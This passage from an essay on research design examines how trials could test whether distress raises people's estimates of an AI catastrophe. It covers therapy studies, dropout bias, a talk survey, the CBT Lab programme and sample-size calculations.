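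Several of Jo's other recommendations have the same problem. Someone who limits their AI news sees less of the evidence, and a course on the limitations of AI supplies new evidence. Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to replace "I will fail because of AI" with "I am currently having the thought 'I will fail because of AI'", without disputing the frightening thought. After weeks of practice, someone might report a lower probability, or decline to give one, even though their expectations hadn't changed.

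Exercise, sleep treatment and medication are better choices because they can reduce distress without anyone mentioning AI. But exercise and sleep also take up time that people might otherwise spend reading frightening posts about AI, and better sleep may improve reasoning as well as mood. Treatment for insomnia often includes some cognitive therapy, so investigators should use only the parts about habits, such as getting up at a fixed time. With medication, the control group can take a placebo, but doctors could ethically prescribe it only to people who were likely to benefit, which would exclude many who are mildly distressed.

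Comparing several treatments would help to show whether distress raises catastrophe estimates. Suppose sleep treatment reduces distress by 0.6 standard deviations and exercise reduces it by 0.3. If distress raises estimates, they should fall about twice as far after sleep treatment, for example by 0.24 in log-odds compared with 0.12. If cognitive therapy also reduces distress by 0.6 but lowers estimates by 0.8 in log-odds, most of that fall probably came from disputing the probability of catastrophe during therapy.

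### Which changes first in therapy?

The best clinical precedent is a study of fear of public speaking. In *Cognitive Mechanisms of Social Anxiety Reduction*, Smits, Rosenfield and colleagues (2006) followed 53 adults with social phobia, an intense fear of other people's judgement, through three treatment sessions within a week. In each session, participants gave a three-minute speech five times to an audience of four. Before each speech they rated how likely ten embarrassments were, such as their mind going blank or people ridiculing them, and how bad each would be. Afterwards they rated the worst fear they had felt. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

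Earlier studies had measured patients only before and after treatment, so they could not show whether fear or beliefs changed first. Their results also differed on which beliefs mattered. One study found that recovery was associated with changes in how bad patients thought the embarrassments would be, but another found that these changes explained nothing beyond changes in how likely patients thought the embarrassments were. Smits and colleagues had 15 sets of ratings per person, so they could examine whether fear or beliefs changed first.

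Average fear started at 68 and fell by about seven points per speech in the first session. When participants rated the embarrassments 10 points less likely before a speech, their fear during it was 2.6 points lower, after adjusting for their fear in the previous speech. When their fear was 10 points lower in one speech, their next probability rating was 1.9 points lower. Probability and fear therefore each seemed to affect the other. Fear also predicted participants' next ratings of how bad the embarrassments would be, but those ratings did not predict later fear.

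The effect of fear on later probability ratings is the kind that the distress-first explanation needs. But a speech that went well could have produced it by lowering both the fear during that speech and the next probability rating. Smits and colleagues had no untreated group in this analysis, and they excluded 9 of the 62 people assigned to the treatments because those nine had attended fewer than two sessions. Participants also saw how each speech turned out, and several speeches without ridicule would give anyone good reason to expect less of it, whereas Hanna can't check her estimate by watching superintelligence arrive repeatedly.

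Another result suggests that people can become calmer without changing their forecasts. Before each speech, participants also rated how afraid they expected to be. Changes in this expectation accounted for 16% to 59% of the fall in fear within a session, compared with 27% to 30% for changes in their probability estimates. Treatment might likewise teach Hanna that she can think about AI without panicking, while her estimate stays at 60%.

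*Cognitive predictors of treatment outcome for exposure therapy*, a later study of social anxiety, measured beliefs and symptoms over overlapping periods, so it could not establish which changed first. It recommends measuring both from session to session. A trial on distress and AI catastrophe estimates could do this with a short weekly survey during treatment. If estimates fell in week two and distress did not fall until week six, the drop in distress probably would not have caused the drop in estimates.

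### Expectations, dropouts and failed treatments

Participants who guess the purpose of a trial may change their answers. If Hanna suspects that the investigators see her estimate as a symptom, she might lower it to please them or keep it high to prove them wrong. The investigators could truthfully describe the trial as a study of wellbeing and forecasting, and put the question about AI among a dozen others, including one about an asteroid. People who expect to feel better tend to report feeling better, so the control group should get something that sounds equally helpful, such as stretching classes if the treatment is running.

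Dropout can lower a group's average estimate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people start running classes as a treatment for distress. Half estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe and half estimate 40%, so the average is 25%. If 20 of the people at 40% quit because they see little point in exercising when a catastrophe may be near, the average among the remaining 80 falls to about 21%. To avoid this error, investigators should keep surveying people who quit and count them in the group they were first assigned to.

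If estimates don't fall after treatment, the investigators need to show that distress fell, because treatments often fail. In a randomised trial by Trimpop and colleagues (2026), online programmes for people waiting for psychotherapy seemed to work no better than just waiting. Suppose each standard deviation of distress raises the log-odds of a person's catastrophe estimate by 0.4. A treatment that reduced distress by only 0.1 standard deviations would then lower an estimate of 20% to 19.4%. Finding no change in estimates after such a weak treatment would be almost no evidence against the view that distress causes high estimates.

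If reading reassuring evidence doesn't lower anyone's estimate, the fact that nobody feels better doesn't show whether high estimates cause distress.

### What the Harvard talk leaves open

The 2026 Harvard talk is the closest thing to the half of this trial that changes beliefs. The audience's mean estimate was about six percentage points higher after the talk than before it. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or sitting among people who were worried about AI. They also didn't measure mood.

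The attendees' average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not just becoming confused. They may be right, but frightened people can also feel certain.

If the talk did upset people, the survey might have missed those it upset most. Of the 129 attendees who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second or could not be matched to it. Many probably left for unrelated reasons, but anyone who left because they found the subject unbearable would be missing too.

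Even a well-run experiment with an audience of 89 would probably be too small to detect an effect on distress. The mean estimate rose by about 0.26 in log-odds, which would add about 0.05 standard deviations of distress at the rate assumed for the two-by-two trial. Investigators need participants whose estimates will change more. Newcomers to the subject moved the most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. A talk like this might well not change AI safety researchers' estimates at all.

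A future event could randomly assign attendees to a talk about AI catastrophe or a talk about something unrelated. Both audiences would report their mood and their estimates that evening and again a week later, when they would feel less pressure to agree with the speaker. In the genetic-testing trial, people who got good news were still somewhat less distressed about the test a year later, so a talk that lowered estimates could also have lasting effects.

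### Has anyone measured estimates during treatment?

Rethink Wellbeing, which offers mental health support to effective altruists, already treats some people who work on AI safety. Its main programme, the CBT Lab, has small online groups practise cognitive behavioural techniques for eight weeks and meet again in week 12. Rethink Wellbeing doesn't appear to have measured participants' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The registration for its 2024 study, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, lists questionnaires on anxiety, depression, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, quality of life, productivity, loneliness, self-esteem and the will to do good, but none on these estimates.

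The programme's participants seem to feel better afterwards. Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues evaluated 218 participants from 2023 to 2025 in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (2026). A combined measure of mental health problems fell by about half a standard deviation over 12 weeks in each year, but the change in anxiety was statistically significant only in 2025. If distress affects estimates as much as the surveys suggest, a participant who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% before the programme would have put it at about 17% afterwards. Few people would notice such a small change in themselves, so the lack of stories about it is only weak evidence that estimates didn't fall.

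Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* reports the closest result about beliefs. After the 2024 programme, one in five participants felt more committed to the ideas of effective altruism, and none reported feeling less committed. Feeling better evidently didn't make many people turn away from the movement. But commitment to effective altruism doesn't measure how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is. A participant could be committed because they care about malaria, and an AI safety researcher could become more committed while their estimate fell from 60% to 40%. Eight of the 59 people who started dropped out and completed no further evaluations.

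Rethink Wellbeing had planned a randomised trial for 2024, but in the study it ran, participants chose their own version of the programme. In its announcement of the 2026–27 programme, it acknowledges that the study had no untreated group and that the improvements are not causal estimates. People often seek help when they feel unusually bad, and some would have recovered anyway.

Adding a question about AI catastrophe to the next programme's surveys would take little work. A fall in estimates would be hard to interpret, because the programme has no control group and teaches cognitive therapy, which could lower estimates by disputing them as well as by reducing distress. A clear finding that estimates stayed the same while distress fell by half a standard deviation would be more useful, because it would make a large effect of distress on estimates less likely.

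### How many people would it take?

Suppose a treatment reduces distress by half a standard deviation compared with the control group, and that the 0.4 figure is entirely causal. Estimates should then fall by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in log-odds. If they have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, this is a fall of d = 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm of a trial is

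2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / 0.1² = 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Investigators can reduce this number by also asking for estimates before the treatment. Much of the variation in final estimates existed before treatment, and adjusting for the first estimate removes it. If first and final estimates correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, and the trial needs 565 people per arm. The table shows how the number changes under less favourable assumptions.

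| Assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for first estimates | 1,570 |
| First and last estimates correlate at 0.8 | 565 |
| They correlate at only 0.6 | 1,005 |
| They correlate at 0.8, but 19% of people miss the final survey | 695 |
| They correlate at 0.8, but the treatment reduces distress by only 0.3 standard deviations | 1,570 |

The 19% is the share of people who started the 2024 CBT Lab but did not complete the week-12 survey. The last row may be the most realistic. Participants improved by about half a standard deviation, but that includes any improvement that would have happened without the Lab.

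Two arms of 565 make 1,130 people, roughly the estimated staff of all AI safety organisations in 2025. Even if the field is larger, most people in it would not be eligible, because participants must be distressed and willing to have their treatment decided at random. If one in five qualified and agreed, the field would have to contain 5,650 people. Investigators would have to recruit more widely, for example among effective altruists, students and the nearly 6,000 people who answer Scott Alexander's annual survey. The results might then not apply to researchers who have spent years on the arguments.

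One trial could test both directions without more people. A two-by-two trial would split 1,130 people into four groups of about 283, which would get the treatment, the evidence, both or neither. Each comparison would still use everyone, with half the participants on each side. The predicted effect of the evidence on distress is also 0.1 standard deviations, so 1,130 people would be enough if distress before the reading correlated at 0.8 with distress after it. Testing whether treatment makes people respond more to the evidence would take about four times as many people, or 4,520, even if that extra effect was also 0.1 standard deviations.

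A much smaller trial could still test versions of the distress-first explanation in which distress has a large effect. With 100 people in each arm and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last estimates, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.48 in log-odds. If the treatment reduced distress by half a standard deviation, that fall would mean an effect of about 0.95 per standard deviation. Hanna's estimate rose by 2.1 in log-odds over her terrible winter. If a two-standard-deviation rise in distress caused this, the effect on her was about that large, so the trial could probably show whether distress typically affects people's estimates as much as it affected hers. If the trial found no difference between the arms, its margin of error of about 0.33 in log-odds would make an average fall from 20% to less than 15% unlikely, but a fall to 17% would still be quite possible.
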